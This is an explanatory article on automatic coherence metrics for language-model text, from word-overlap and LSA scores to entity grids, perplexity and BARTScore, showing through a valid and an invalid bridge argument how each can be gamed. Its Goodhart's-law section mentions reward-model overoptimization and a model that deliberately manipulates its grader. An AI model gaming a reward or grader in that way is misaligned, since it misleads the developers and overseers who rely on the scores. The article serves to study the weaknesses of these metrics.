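# Automatic coherence metrics for language model text and how they can be gamed

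## What coherence means and why it is scored

An automatic coherence metric is a program that scores how well the parts of a text, or of a collection of texts, hang together. The simplest metrics count the words that neighbouring sentences share, and the newest use a large language model to rate the text. Teachers, researchers and AI developers use these scores because human readers are slow and expensive. How much to trust the scores depends first on what "hang together" means, which linguists have argued about since the 1970s.

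### Cohesion, and what the reader adds

Much of the argument goes back to *Cohesion in English*, a 1976 book by the linguists M.A.K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan. Cohesion consists of the visible links between sentences, such as repeated words, pronouns and connectives. Halliday and Hasan called a single link a tie. As Jenei (2024), in *Referential Cohesion in Academic Writing*, explains their scheme, a tie exists wherever a reader needs one element of the text in order to interpret another, and English has five kinds:

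- Reference: "Wash and core six cooking apples. Put them into a fireproof dish." The word "them" leads back to the apples.
- Substitution: "This pen has run dry. Pass me the red one." Here "one" stands in for "pen".
- Ellipsis: "Two of the boats leaked. The third did not." The reader supplies the missing "boat" and "leak".
- Conjunction: "The road flooded. So the bus turned back."
- Lexical cohesion: "The council closed the bridge in March. The crossing reopened in May." A near-synonym makes the link; plain repetition would do as well.

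A program can find and count many of these ties. Graesser, McNamara and colleagues (2004) presented a well-known tool for this in *Coh-metrix*. Standard readability formulas rely on the length of words and sentences. Coh-Metrix also measures cohesion, using dictionaries, grammatical parsers and statistics of word meaning.

A text is coherent if a reader can join its parts into one consistent whole, and the reader does much of the joining. Morgan's *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension* shows this with Halliday and Hasan's own example, a recipe in which "them" refers to some apples. The words alone don't settle what "them" means. The reader picks the apples by assuming that the writer is rational and that the recipe makes sense. Morgan therefore argues that Halliday and Hasan had things backwards, because they derived coherence from the tie between "them" and the apples, when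 readers can identify that tie only by presuming coherence.

Carrell (1982), in *Cohesion Is Not Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion from schema theory, which treats reading as an interaction between the text and what the reader already knows. She argued that analyzing only the text's features cannot account for coherence. She also warned language teachers not to expect cohesion theory to solve their students' problems with coherence.

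Both objections concern the definition of coherence, so they leave open whether tie counts track readers' judgements. A count can fail as a definition and still be a decent predictor, much as temperature helps a doctor spot an infection. But it is most useful as a predictor when nobody is trying to change it, because the count can be raised without making the text more coherent.

### Texts that have one property and lack another

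In 1980 the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed that a coherent text must meet three conditions: cohesion, consistency and relevance. Maimon and Tsarfaty's *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) spells them out for use in software. There, cohesion requires that sentences share a reference to some entity or stand in a relation such as cause or contrast, whether or not a connective marks that relation. Consistency requires that all the sentences could be true in a single world. Relevance requires that each sentence bear on the topic and the context. Their *CoheSentia* (2023), which presents a collection of machine-written stories with human coherence ratings, describes the three conditions as the formal, logical and pragmatic sides of a text.

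Two of their examples show how a text can meet one condition and fail another. The first is "My father is dead now. That's why he has decided to smoke a pipe." The sentences are linked, since "he" refers to the father and "that's why" introduces a reason, but a dead man can't decide to smoke. In the second, a narrator spills a chemical on one hand, a professor rushes the narrator to the emergency bath, and the story ends with "He is a great musician." That last sentence is linked to the one before it and contradicts nothing, but it is irrelevant to the story. Linguists would say that the passage keeps a degree of local coherence, the connection between neighbouring sentences, but loses global coherence, which is how well the whole text holds together.

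Many programs have learned about coherence from a single task, putting shuffled sentences back in their original order. Maimon and Tsarfaty object that this oversimplifies coherence, and the two examples support them, because the musician would be just as irrelevant in any other position.

Topical continuity, the degree to which successive sentences stay on the same subject, is narrower than coherence. The linguist Liisa Lautamatti gave it an early systematic treatment in 1978 with topical structure analysis. *DECOR* (2024), a study of essays by learners of English, describes this as an analysis of the types of progression writers use to advance a topic. Fluency is narrower still, since it means grammatical, natural-sounding wording, whatever the content.

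The remaining terms come from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Factual truth is a property of single statements, and a text can be coherent even if none of its statements are true. Morgan gives the example "The world is flat. It says so in the Encyclopedia." This is coherent because readers can see that the second statement is offered as evidence for the first.

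| Text | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed. We will be late for dinner." | Coherence | Visible ties |
| "Bridges carry traffic. No bridge has ever carried traffic." | Cohesion, topical continuity | Coherence |
| "Bridge shut yesterday. Engineer he find crack." | Coherence | Fluency |
| "Paris is in France. So Mount Everest is in Asia." | Truth in each statement | Validity |
| "Whatever is made of cheese melts in sunlight. The Moon is made of cheese. So the Moon melts in sunlight." | Validity | Soundness |

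### The bridge pair

Two short arguments bring most of these distinctions together. The valid version runs:

> Every cracked bridge is unsafe. This bridge is cracked. So this bridge is unsafe.

The invalid version runs:

> Every unsafe bridge is cracked. This bridge is cracked. So this bridge is unsafe.

The two versions use the same words the same number of times. The only difference is that "cracked" and "unsafe" are swapped in the opening sentence. In the valid version, every cracked bridge is unsafe and this bridge is cracked, so it must be unsafe. The invalid version draws the same conclusion from the premises that every unsafe bridge is cracked and that this bridge is cracked. The conclusion does not follow, because those premises allow a cracked bridge to be safe. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

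The first version is valid but unsound. Its opening premise is false, since plenty of bridges have harmless hairline cracks. The conclusion might still be true in either version, if the bridge is in fact falling down.

The invalid version also passes Reinhart's test. Its sentences have ties, could all be true in one world, and are all on topic. A metric that measured coherence perfectly in her sense could therefore give a perfect score to an argument that proves nothing. It is also reasonable to call the invalid version incoherent because "so" signals a consequence that doesn't follow, but a metric built on that definition would have to check logic, which is much harder than checking links. A score computed from word counts alone cannot distinguish the two versions.

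The gap matters in practice because many language models now write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. People look to the trace to decide whether to believe the answer, but there is far too much text for them to read. A coherence score is an appealing substitute, but it would have to catch problems like the second bridge.

### Who wants a score, and for what

Developers of text generators were early users of automatic metrics. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes how, before today's chatbots, human judgement was the gold standard but was expensive, so researchers used automatic metrics to track daily progress and tune their systems. Human evaluation also lacked rigour. In one sample of research papers cited in the survey, only 55% reported how many people had taken part. Studies with human raters often asked for separate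 grades for fluency, coherence and correctness. This separation was useful because text could be fluent without being grounded in fact, a problem that already worried Celikyilmaz and colleagues.

Coherence scores are also widely used to mark essays written by native speakers and language learners. Researchers who study language models use them to filter thousands of generated answers, discarding those below some threshold as garbled and analysing the rest. A developer can also use the score as a reward in training, so that the model shifts towards whatever raises it.

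Besides counts of ties, the metrics used for these purposes include generative perplexity, which measures how predictable a generated text is to a fixed language model (lower means more predictable). A distributional metric compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and does not score individual texts. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts; *DECOR* mentions a 2023 study that tried GPT-4 as a judge of discourse coherence.

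The uses also differ in how much they optimize for the score. A researcher ranking five finished systems chooses among them once. A student can practise against a marking program for months. A training run may adjust a model over many thousands of steps, each meant to raise the score.

### Goodhart's law

Gaming a coherence metric means raising its score without improving the coherence it should measure, whether or not anyone intends to. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The idea is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a coherence metric, the regularity is the link between the score and readers' sense that a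 text holds together.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, three of which require no intent to cheat. In the regressional kind, the score equals quality plus noise, so picking the highest scores selects for lucky noise as well as quality. This affects every inexact metric. In the extremal kind, selection favors texts unlike any for which the relation between score and quality was checked. For example, a metric calibrated on ordinary essays may behave oddly on a text with a connective in every clause. The causal kind arises when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. If informative answers are both better and longer, the reward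 model may use length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

The fourth kind is adversarial, in which someone with different aims works out what the metric responds to and supplies it. A student who pads an essay with "furthermore" is one example, and a model that deliberately manipulated its grader would be another. The 2022 paper ruled out such manipulation in its own experiments on the grounds that the models were too weak, but warned that later models might be capable of it.

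Drift and manipulation can produce identical texts, but they require different defences. Keeping the formula secret makes it harder for a student to manipulate the score, but it doesn't prevent drift in a training run, which uses only the scores and not the formula itself.

Nor does optimisation always ruin a measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. They define four outcomes:

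- No Goodhart effect: the score stays informative and the goal climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between score and goal fades to zero among the top scorers, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal sinks to its minimum.

The outcome depends on how the errors behave. Suppose G and ξ both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and quality varies more than error does (a > b). The expected goal among the selected cases then grows roughly as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold m. With a = 3, b = 1 and no covariance, each extra point of score still brings three quarters of a point of real quality. In a contrasting example, where the errors are occasionally enormous and the largest fall mostly on cases where the goal is low, the expected goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold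 rises.

For coherence, the question is whether a given metric wildly overrates any texts, and whether those texts are bad. The formulas transfer only loosely, since many coherence scores have a maximum and these examples assume a score that can rise without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical study of how real metrics behave at the extremes.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

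Researchers can prove mathematically from a metric's formula which texts must get the best score. Such a proof needs no human raters and holds without exception for that formula under its assumptions. It does not show whether any real writer or model would ever produce those texts.

A perturbation test damages a text in a known way, such as by shuffling its sentences, and checks whether the score falls. If the score doesn't change, the metric can't detect that damage. A lower score is only weak evidence that the metric works, because a metric that detects shuffled sentences may well miss two swapped words in a premise. Tests on faulty reasoning check for that weakness directly, using arguments that are fluent and on topic but wrong.

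Comparisons with human ratings show how closely a metric agrees with readers, usually on texts that were not written to score well. Good agreement supports using the metric on similar texts, but it is a poor guide to what happens once the score becomes a target. The most direct evidence on that comes from optimisation experiments, in which researchers train a model to score highly or search for text that does, then measure quality independently. Each experiment covers only one metric, one optimisation method and one level of effort.

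Reports from actual use, such as those about the gibberish essays that critics have fed to marking software, involve software whose scores have real consequences. But these reports lack controls, and people seldom write about marking software that works.

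## Scores computed from shared words, topics and entities

The oldest coherence metrics need no language model. They are based on which words recur from one sentence to the next, how similar neighbouring sentences are overall, and what grammatical role each noun plays. Anyone can recompute them by hand on a short text, which makes it easy to see what they leave out.

### Overlap and connective counts

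The best-known source of such counts is Coh-Metrix, which Graesser, McNamara and colleagues presented in 2004. Its developers started with cohesion, then broadened the tool because researchers wanted measures of many other features of language. McNamara, Graesser and colleagues write in their book on Coh-Metrix that the team has collected and evaluated hundreds of indices, many of which concern single words or single sentences.

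The ones that matter here come under the heading of referential cohesion, where Coh-Metrix lists noun overlap, argument overlap and content word overlap. Noun overlap is the simplest. For each pair of adjacent sentences the program writes down 1 if they share a noun and 0 if they don't, then takes the average. For a text of n sentences:

> noun overlap = (adjacent pairs that share a noun) / (n − 1)

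Argument overlap is more lenient, since it also matches "bridge" with "bridges" and one "she" with another. Content word overlap brings in verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and measures what proportion of these words the two sentences have in common. Connective density needs only a list of words such as "so", "because" and "however":

> connective density = 1,000 × (connectives) / (words)

In the text "The council closed the bridge. It had a crack. So the engineers came.", neither adjacent pair of sentences shares a noun, so noun overlap is 0. There is one connective ("So") in 13 words, or about 77 per thousand. If the writer changes "It" to "The bridge", noun overlap rises to 1/2, though hardly any reader needed the change because it was obvious what "it" meant. In a longer passage with several candidates for "it", the same edit might help the reader, and the index would rise in the same way.

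The easiest way to raise these scores is to repeat a noun from the previous sentence and start the new one with a connective. "Spain exports oranges. My cousin plays chess" has a noun overlap of 0 and no connectives. "Spain exports oranges. Therefore my cousin in Spain plays chess" has the maximum noun overlap of 1 and a connective density of 100 per thousand words. The second version is worse because "therefore" signals a link that doesn't exist.

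### Similarity between adjacent sentences

Word overlap also misses the connection between sentences that discuss the same subject in different words. Foltz (1996), *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, explains a statistical method that addresses this, latent semantic analysis (LSA). A program takes a large body of writing and builds a table with one row for each word and one column for each document, which may be as short as a sentence. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that document. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, then compresses the table, typically to between 100 and 300 dimensions. Each word ends up with a vector, a list of that many numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

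Foltz illustrates this with two sentences about the Panama Canal. One reports that the U.S.S. Nashville arrived in Colon harbor, and the other mentions a warship in Colon harbor. "Nashville" and "warship" get similar vectors because they appear with similar words, although nobody programmed in the fact that the Nashville was a ship.

The vector for a sentence is the average of the vectors for its words. To compare two sentences, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

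> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The coherence score of a text is then the average over neighbouring sentences:

> coherence = [cos(S₁, S₂) + cos(S₂, S₃) + … + cos(Sₙ₋₁, Sₙ)] / (n − 1)

Researchers usually cite Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*, for this score. It is now easy to compute, for instance with the *coherence* function in the R package LSAfun. In the function's documentation, "local coherence" means each cosine and "global coherence" means their mean.

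The second label overstates what the formula measures, which is topical continuity between neighbouring sentences. The formula never compares the first sentence with the ninth, so a text could wander from bridge repair to steel, then to steel drums and then to carnival, and score well at every step. The cosine also doesn't depend on which sentence comes first, so a text with its sentences in reverse order gets exactly the same score as the original.

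Within those limits, LSA does detect something that word repetition alone misses. Foltz describes a trial on four versions of a text about heart disease that McNamara and colleagues had written for a comprehension study. They strengthened local coherence by replacing pronouns with noun phrases and adding descriptive detail, and strengthened what they called macro coherence by adding topic headers and sentences linking the paragraphs. For the trial, researchers trained LSA on 830 sentences from encyclopedia articles about the heart and, for comparison, computed the same average cosine from the uncompressed word counts.

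| Version of the text | Mean LSA cosine | Mean word-overlap cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Low local, low macro coherence | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| Low local, high macro coherence | 0.205 | 0.150 |
| High local, low macro coherence | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| High local, high macro coherence | 0.242 | 0.162 |

The LSA score rises with each kind of revision, while word overlap barely changes. Readers' comprehension also tracked the LSA score and not word overlap, though four texts are weak evidence. The best version scores only 0.242, on a scale where identical sentences score 1, so a high score is not in itself a sign of good writing. Scores also depend on the text used to train LSA, so a cut-off chosen for one corpus has no clear meaning for another.

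Landauer, one of LSA's developers and a co-author of the 1998 paper, reported success in using it to grade essays. But he called it insufficient for scoring mathematical answers and short written ones, both of which are similar to an argument of three short sentences.

Modern systems usually replace LSA with sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a neural network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, but still compare the vectors by cosine. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 and tracks a conversation between two language models by a distance, 1 minus the cosine. The stated reason for using embeddings, that two texts can converge in meaning without converging in wording, also motivated LSA. In that study, a shrinking distance is a sign that the models are converging, but the same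 change would improve a coherence score built on that cosine.

Unlike an average of word vectors, an embedding model can also take word order into account. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical LSA vectors, but their embeddings can differ. The difference may be small, since the sentences share a topic and topic similarity is a large part of what these models learn.

A writer can raise an adjacent-similarity score by repeating what the previous sentence said. Reusing its vocabulary raises the score under LSA, and a close paraphrase should raise it under embeddings. Copying the sentence gives a cosine of 1, the maximum, under either method.

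### The entity grid

A cosine between word-count vectors doesn't take grammar into account. In *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), Barzilay and Lapata proposed a score that does, drawing on centering theory, a linguistic account of how a text's focus moves among the people and things it mentions. According to this theory, readers find a text more coherent when successive sentences stay with the same entity than when they keep shifting to a new one. Writers also tend to put the most prominent entities in prominent grammatical positions, especially the subject.

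The program turns each text into a grid with a row for every sentence and a column for every entity. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. If an entity appears twice in one sentence, the program records the higher-ranking role, with subject first, object second and other roles last. If the verb is passive, the program records the underlying role, so Microsoft gets an O in "Microsoft is accused".

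Here is the grid for a text of three sentences:

| Sentence | inspectors | bridge | crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors closed the bridge. | S | O | – |
| The bridge had a crack. | – | S | O |
| The crack frightened the inspectors. | O | – | S |

The program then reads down each column and records the transitions from one sentence to the next. The inspectors' column gives [S –] and [– O], the bridge's gives [O S] and [S –], and the crack's gives [– O] and [O S]. Each of these three types occurs twice among the six transitions, so each has a probability of 1/3. The program computes its score using only the list of these probabilities.

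Swapping the first two sentences produces a different grid:

| Sentence | inspectors | bridge | crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge had a crack. | – | S | O |
| The inspectors closed the bridge. | S | O | – |
| The crack frightened the inspectors. | O | – | S |

Now the columns give two each of [– S], [S O] and [O –]. The two orders have no transition type in common. Noun overlap is the same in both, because each adjacent pair shares exactly one noun in either order. So the grid contains information about sentence order that simple overlap lacks.

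It doesn't follow that the swapped text is worse. It reads perfectly well, and some people will prefer it because the crack now comes before the closure that it presumably caused. Nothing in the grid settles the matter. Barzilay and Lapata leave that to a ranking model, which multiplies each transition probability by a weight and adds up the results:

> score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

A support vector machine, a type of learning algorithm, learns the weights from pairs of texts in which one counts as more coherent. It sets them so that the more coherent text scores higher in as many pairs as possible. In most of the work, each pair was a real news article or accident report and a copy with its sentences shuffled, on the assumption that the original order was coherent.

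Suppose training gives [O S] a weight of 3, [S O] a weight of −3 and everything else 0. The inspectors' text then scores 3 × 1/3 = 1 in its original order and −1 after the swap. With the signs reversed, the swapped text would score higher. The grid shows that the pattern has changed, but the training texts alone determine which pattern counts as better.

Different kinds of writing have different patterns of entity transitions. Barzilay and Lapata found that weights learned on earthquake stories did considerably worse on accident reports, and vice versa. They concluded that the transitions capture style and genre as well as coherence. The accident reports were also very repetitive, with "the pilot" and "the airplane" in sentence after sentence. When the program recorded only whether an entity was present, and not its grammatical role, the grids of the original reports looked much like those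 of their shuffled copies.

On real texts the grids are larger and mostly empty. One of Barzilay and Lapata's examples, a six-sentence summary of the Microsoft antitrust case, has 15 entities and therefore 75 transitions of length two. [S –] occurs six times, so its probability is 6/75, or 0.08. The most common transition is [– –], an entity missing from two sentences in a row, with a probability of 0.59. There are 16 possible transitions of length two. The best models in the ordering experiments used sequences of up to three sentences. Some versions computed separate probabilities for entities that appear at least twice in a text, so that the more prominent entities had their own weights.

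Building the columns also introduces errors. The program has to work out that "Microsoft Corp." and "the company" are the same thing, a task called coreference resolution. The best tools of the time scored about 70% on newspaper text, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false links. As a fallback, Barzilay and Lapata tried treating nouns as the same entity only if they were identical. Under that rule, "Microsoft", "Corp." and "company" get three separate columns.

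The easiest way to try to game this kind of score is to make one noun the subject of every sentence. Barzilay and Lapata expected coherent texts to have a few dense columns, made up mostly of subjects and objects, and a column is densest when it has an entry for every sentence, as [S S S] does. Whether the edit raises the score depends on the learned weights, so somebody gaming the score would have to try it and see, which takes almost no effort. The edit also doesn't restrict what the sentences assert. "The bridge opened. The bridge sneezed. The bridge resigned." has one column, [S S S], the same column it would have if every sentence made sense.

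### The bridge pair by hand

We can now apply all of these metrics to the two arguments about the cracked bridge. The valid one is "Every cracked bridge is unsafe. This bridge is cracked. So this bridge is unsafe." The invalid one is the same except that it opens with "Every unsafe bridge is cracked."

Each sentence gets a vector that counts its words. The first sentence of the valid version has five different words, so its vector has length √5. The second has four, so its vector has length √4. They share "bridge", "is" and "cracked", so their cosine is 3/(√5 · √4), or about 0.67. The last sentence has five words and shares "this", "bridge" and "is" with the second, so that pair has the same cosine.

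The opening sentence of the invalid version contains the same five words in a different order, so its vector and both cosines are identical. Leaving out function words such as "is" and "this" changes the cosines to about 0.82 and 0.50 in both versions. LSA also gives both versions the same scores, because the average of the five word vectors doesn't depend on their order.

| Measure | Valid version | Invalid version |
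|---|---|---|
| Noun overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Connectives per 1,000 words | 71 | 71 |
| Mean cosine of word-count vectors | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entity grid column for "bridge" | [S S S] | [S S S] |

The grid has only one column because "bridge" is the only noun. It leaves out "cracked" and "unsafe" because they are adjectives, even though swapping them ruins the argument. The text about a bridge that sneezed and resigned has the same grid, so it would get the same score as both arguments under any set of weights.

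No score built only on these quantities can separate the valid argument from the invalid one. The four rows are identical for both, so any formula must return the same output, whatever its weights, its training data or its way of combining the rows. Yet repeating a sentence raises the score even though it adds nothing to the argument. Writing "This bridge is cracked" twice in a row adds a third cosine, equal to 1, which lifts the mean from 0.67 to 0.78 in both arguments.

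A parser might take "is cracked" for a passive verb, in which case Barzilay and Lapata's rule would put an O in the grid. The valid version would become [S O S] and the invalid one [O O S], and a ranking model could then tell them apart. If "rusty" replaced "cracked", the two versions would have the same grid, even though one would still be fallacious.

Sentence embeddings are the more serious exception because they can reflect word order. The two opening sentences may well get slightly different vectors, and the mean cosines may differ in the second or third decimal place. But there is no reason to expect the valid argument to score higher, since validity depends on how all three sentences fit together and each cosine measures only how similar two of them are in meaning. If anything, "Every unsafe bridge is cracked" looks like the closer match for "This bridge is cracked", since both end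 by calling a bridge cracked.

### Graphs, neural grids and discourse relations

*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) describes the main ways researchers have extended the entity grid since 2008. Some early extensions kept the grid and linked semantically related entities or added features of individual entities.

Guinaudeau and Strube's 2013 entity graph links any two sentences that share an entity, however far apart they are. In its simplest form, the score is the average number of later sentences that each sentence links to. It requires no training, and it partly addresses the complaint that a text can drift even when every pair of neighbouring sentences seems coherent. But it is less sensitive to order than the grid. In the inspectors' text, every sentence shares an entity with every other, so there are three links among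 three sentences and the score is 1 both before and after the swap. The bridge pair also scores 1 in both versions. A writer can raise the score just by mentioning the same thing in every sentence.

Neural grids, from 2017 onwards, feed the grid to a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise patterns in tables and images. The network can learn longer and more complicated patterns than a list of transition probabilities can capture. A network given only the grid still cannot distinguish two texts whose grids are identical. A writer can also still try the entity-stuffing edit, but would find it harder to predict which pattern the network scores highest.

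Other work uses discourse relations, such as cause, contrast and example, which connect one statement to another. In 2011 Lin and colleagues built a grid whose cells recorded the part each entity played in these relations. Mesgar and Strube later called this conceptually flawed because a relation such as "result" holds between sentences and is not a property of the entities in them. Fewer researchers took up discourse relations than entities, which Liu and Strube attributed largely to the poor performance of early parsers.

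Their own paper combines entities with relations between sentences, and illustrates the need for both with a short story about a man named John, a strike and a trip to the airport. A sentence about the strike shares no entity with the next sentence, so an entity model has trouble connecting them, although a reader easily sees that the second gives an instance of what the first described. A model that uses only relations can miss a change of entity. If "John" became "Maria" in the last sentence, the relation of result might still hold, but readers would wonder who Maria was.

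Liu and Strube's program draws an "entity" link between two sentences that share a noun or refer to the same thing. It also runs a discourse parser over adjacent sentences and adds a link labelled with the relation it finds. Liu and Strube tried two ways of using these links. The first is a custom neural network that takes in the sentences, entities and relations together and lets each sentence draw only on links that involve it. The second lists the links in a prompt, with entries such as "sentence 3, result, sentence 4". Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, then rates the text's coherence as low, medium or high. Using entity and relation information together improved agreement with human labels on three datasets.

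The added links don't distinguish the two versions of the bridge passage. All three sentences mention the bridge, so the entity links are the same in both. "So" marks the final sentence as a result, and a parser that relies on the connective will label it that way whether or not the conclusion follows, because "result" describes how the writer presents the step. The network and the language model also take the sentences themselves as input, so they could in principle detect the swapped adjectives, but the entities and relations would not help. The easy edits still work too, since repeating a name adds an entity link and starting the next sentence with "so" adds a relation.

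## Scores computed with language models

A language model processes the words of a text in order, so unlike a noun count or an entity grid, it can in principle give the two bridge arguments different scores. A metric can use the model's probabilities or its hidden states. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes at each token and uses to produce those probabilities.

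### Classifiers trained on damaged text

Barzilay and Lapata's ranking model learned its weights from original articles and their shuffled copies. A neural network can learn from the same material without an entity grid. *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence* (Li and Jurafsky, 2017) studied networks that learn to distinguish coherent from incoherent text. Li and Jurafsky hoped to avoid relying on metrics that each cover one aspect of coherence in a narrow domain.

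Training such a classifier takes no human ratings. A program collects texts written by people, labels them 1, makes damaged copies and labels those 0. The network reduces each text to a single number z, which a standard formula converts into the probability that the text is an original:

> coherence score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 2, the score is 0.88, and if z is −2, it is 0.12. The training penalty is −log(score) for an original and −log(1 − score) for a damaged copy. For a score of 0.88, the penalty is therefore 0.13 for an original and 2.13 for a damaged copy. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

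What the classifier learns depends on how the text is damaged. According to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, researchers have mostly shuffled the sentences or inserted one from an unrelated document. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, made inserted sentences harder to detect. They used a search program to find similar summaries, then replaced one sentence of the original summary with a sentence from a similar one. Because the new sentence is on a similar subject, the classifier is less likely to detect it just by spotting an off-topic word.

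A classifier trained to distinguish original texts from damaged copies can score a single text without a source document or human texts for comparison. This works only if incoherence in real texts resembles the damage in the training set. A score of 0.88 means only that the text is more like the originals than the damaged copies, so it may still be incoherent in other ways.

### Generative perplexity

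Generative perplexity needs no training examples of good and bad text, only an existing language model to act as the scorer. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the formula is:

> perplexity = exp( −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)] / (T − 1) )

Each p is the probability the scorer gave to the token that actually came next. The first token usually goes unscored because nothing precedes it.

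Take "The bridge is closed." and suppose, with invented figures, that the scorer gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the text before it |
|---|---|
| bridge | 1/256 |
| is | 1/4 |
| closed | 1/16 |
| . | 1/4 |

The product of the four probabilities is 1/65,536. Its fourth root is 1/16, and the perplexity is the inverse, 16. The scorer's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. If the sentence were "The bridge is sneezing." and "sneezing" had a probability of 1/65,536, with the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity would be 128.

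Researchers usually score a collection by pooling the tokens of all its texts, which gives long texts more influence. They can also average the logarithm of each text's perplexity, which weights all texts equally. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used the first method to compare text generators and the second in their tests on damaged texts, so two figures called "generative perplexity" may not be comparable even with the same scorer.

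In ordinary perplexity, the model under evaluation assigns probabilities to fixed human texts, and a lower figure means that it predicts human writing better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, describe generative perplexity as a reversal of these roles, in which a fixed scorer assigns probabilities to texts the model has written. Generative perplexity is common in work on diffusion language models, which refine many words in parallel rather than writing from left to right. The exact probability that these models assign to a given human text is generally too hard to compute, but researchers can easily generate samples and score them. The usual scorer is GPT-2 Large, an open model OpenAI released in 2019.

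Predictability to GPT-2 Large is not the same thing as coherence, or even as resemblance to human writing. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, generated text with all four sizes of GPT-2 and scored it with GPT-2 Large:

| Generator | Generative perplexity (lower means more predictable) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.5 |

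The model that also does the scoring gets the best score, ahead of the larger and more capable GPT-2 XL. Human writing scores worse than both, with a perplexity of about 19 in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison on web text, against about 7 for GPT-2 Large. Ranking these sources by perplexity alone would therefore place GPT-2 Large above the human writing it was trained to imitate.

A generator can also lower its perplexity by producing less varied text, so researchers usually report token entropy alongside it. This statistic measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over different words:

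> token entropy = −[p(w₁) log p(w₁) + p(w₂) log p(w₂) + …]

Here p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are the word w. A text that repeats one word, such as "the the the", has an entropy of 0, and a text that uses four words equally often has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. Low entropy is a sign of repetition, but entropy doesn't depend on word order, so it adds no information about coherence.

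Generative perplexity can score a single text without a source or a collection of human-written texts. The two versions in the bridge pair will almost certainly get different scores, but it is hard to guess which will be lower. Each version repeats a phrase ("bridge is unsafe" in the valid one, "bridge is cracked" in the invalid one), and repetition makes words easier to predict. A scoring model that had learned some logic might assign the valid conclusion a higher probability, but this effect would be hard to separate from everything else that affects the probabilities of those words.

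### BARTScore

A summary can be smooth and still have little to do with the article it summarizes. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, addressed this by making the probabilities depend on a second text. Their scorer, BART, is a language model that takes in one text and assigns probabilities to another, token by token. With x as the text it takes in and y as the text it scores, the general formula is:

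> BARTScore = ω₁ log p(y₁ | x) + ω₂ log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + ω_m log p(y_m | y₁ … y_m₋₁, x)

The weights ω let some tokens count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried several schemes, such as ignoring function words, and found none that beat equal weights. With equal weights, the score is usually an average per token, as in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022). The score is always 0 or below, and closer to 0 is better.

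In that form, BARTScore is the negative logarithm of a perplexity conditioned on x. If a summary had a perplexity of 16 under BART, its score would be −log 16, or about −2.77.

The meaning of the score depends on which texts play the parts of x and y. Yuan and colleagues describe four set-ups:

| Set-up | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|
| Source to generated text | Could this text have come from the source? |
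| Human reference to generated text | Is the content of the generated text in the reference? |
| Generated text to human reference | Does the generated text cover what the reference covers? |
| Average of both reference directions | How much do the two overlap in meaning? |

They use the first set-up for coherence, fluency and factual accuracy, so a summary gets one number for all three, and you can't tell from a low score which is at fault. The underlying assumption is that a good text is easy to generate from its source. A summary that copies whole sentences from the article should therefore score well, since copied words are easy to predict, even if the sentences make an odd sequence.

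BARTScore can score a single text without a collection of human texts, but it requires the source text to measure coherence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues adapted it to standalone passages by leaving the source empty, and warned that this departs from the original design. Without a source, the score is close to generative perplexity with a different scoring model.

### UniEval

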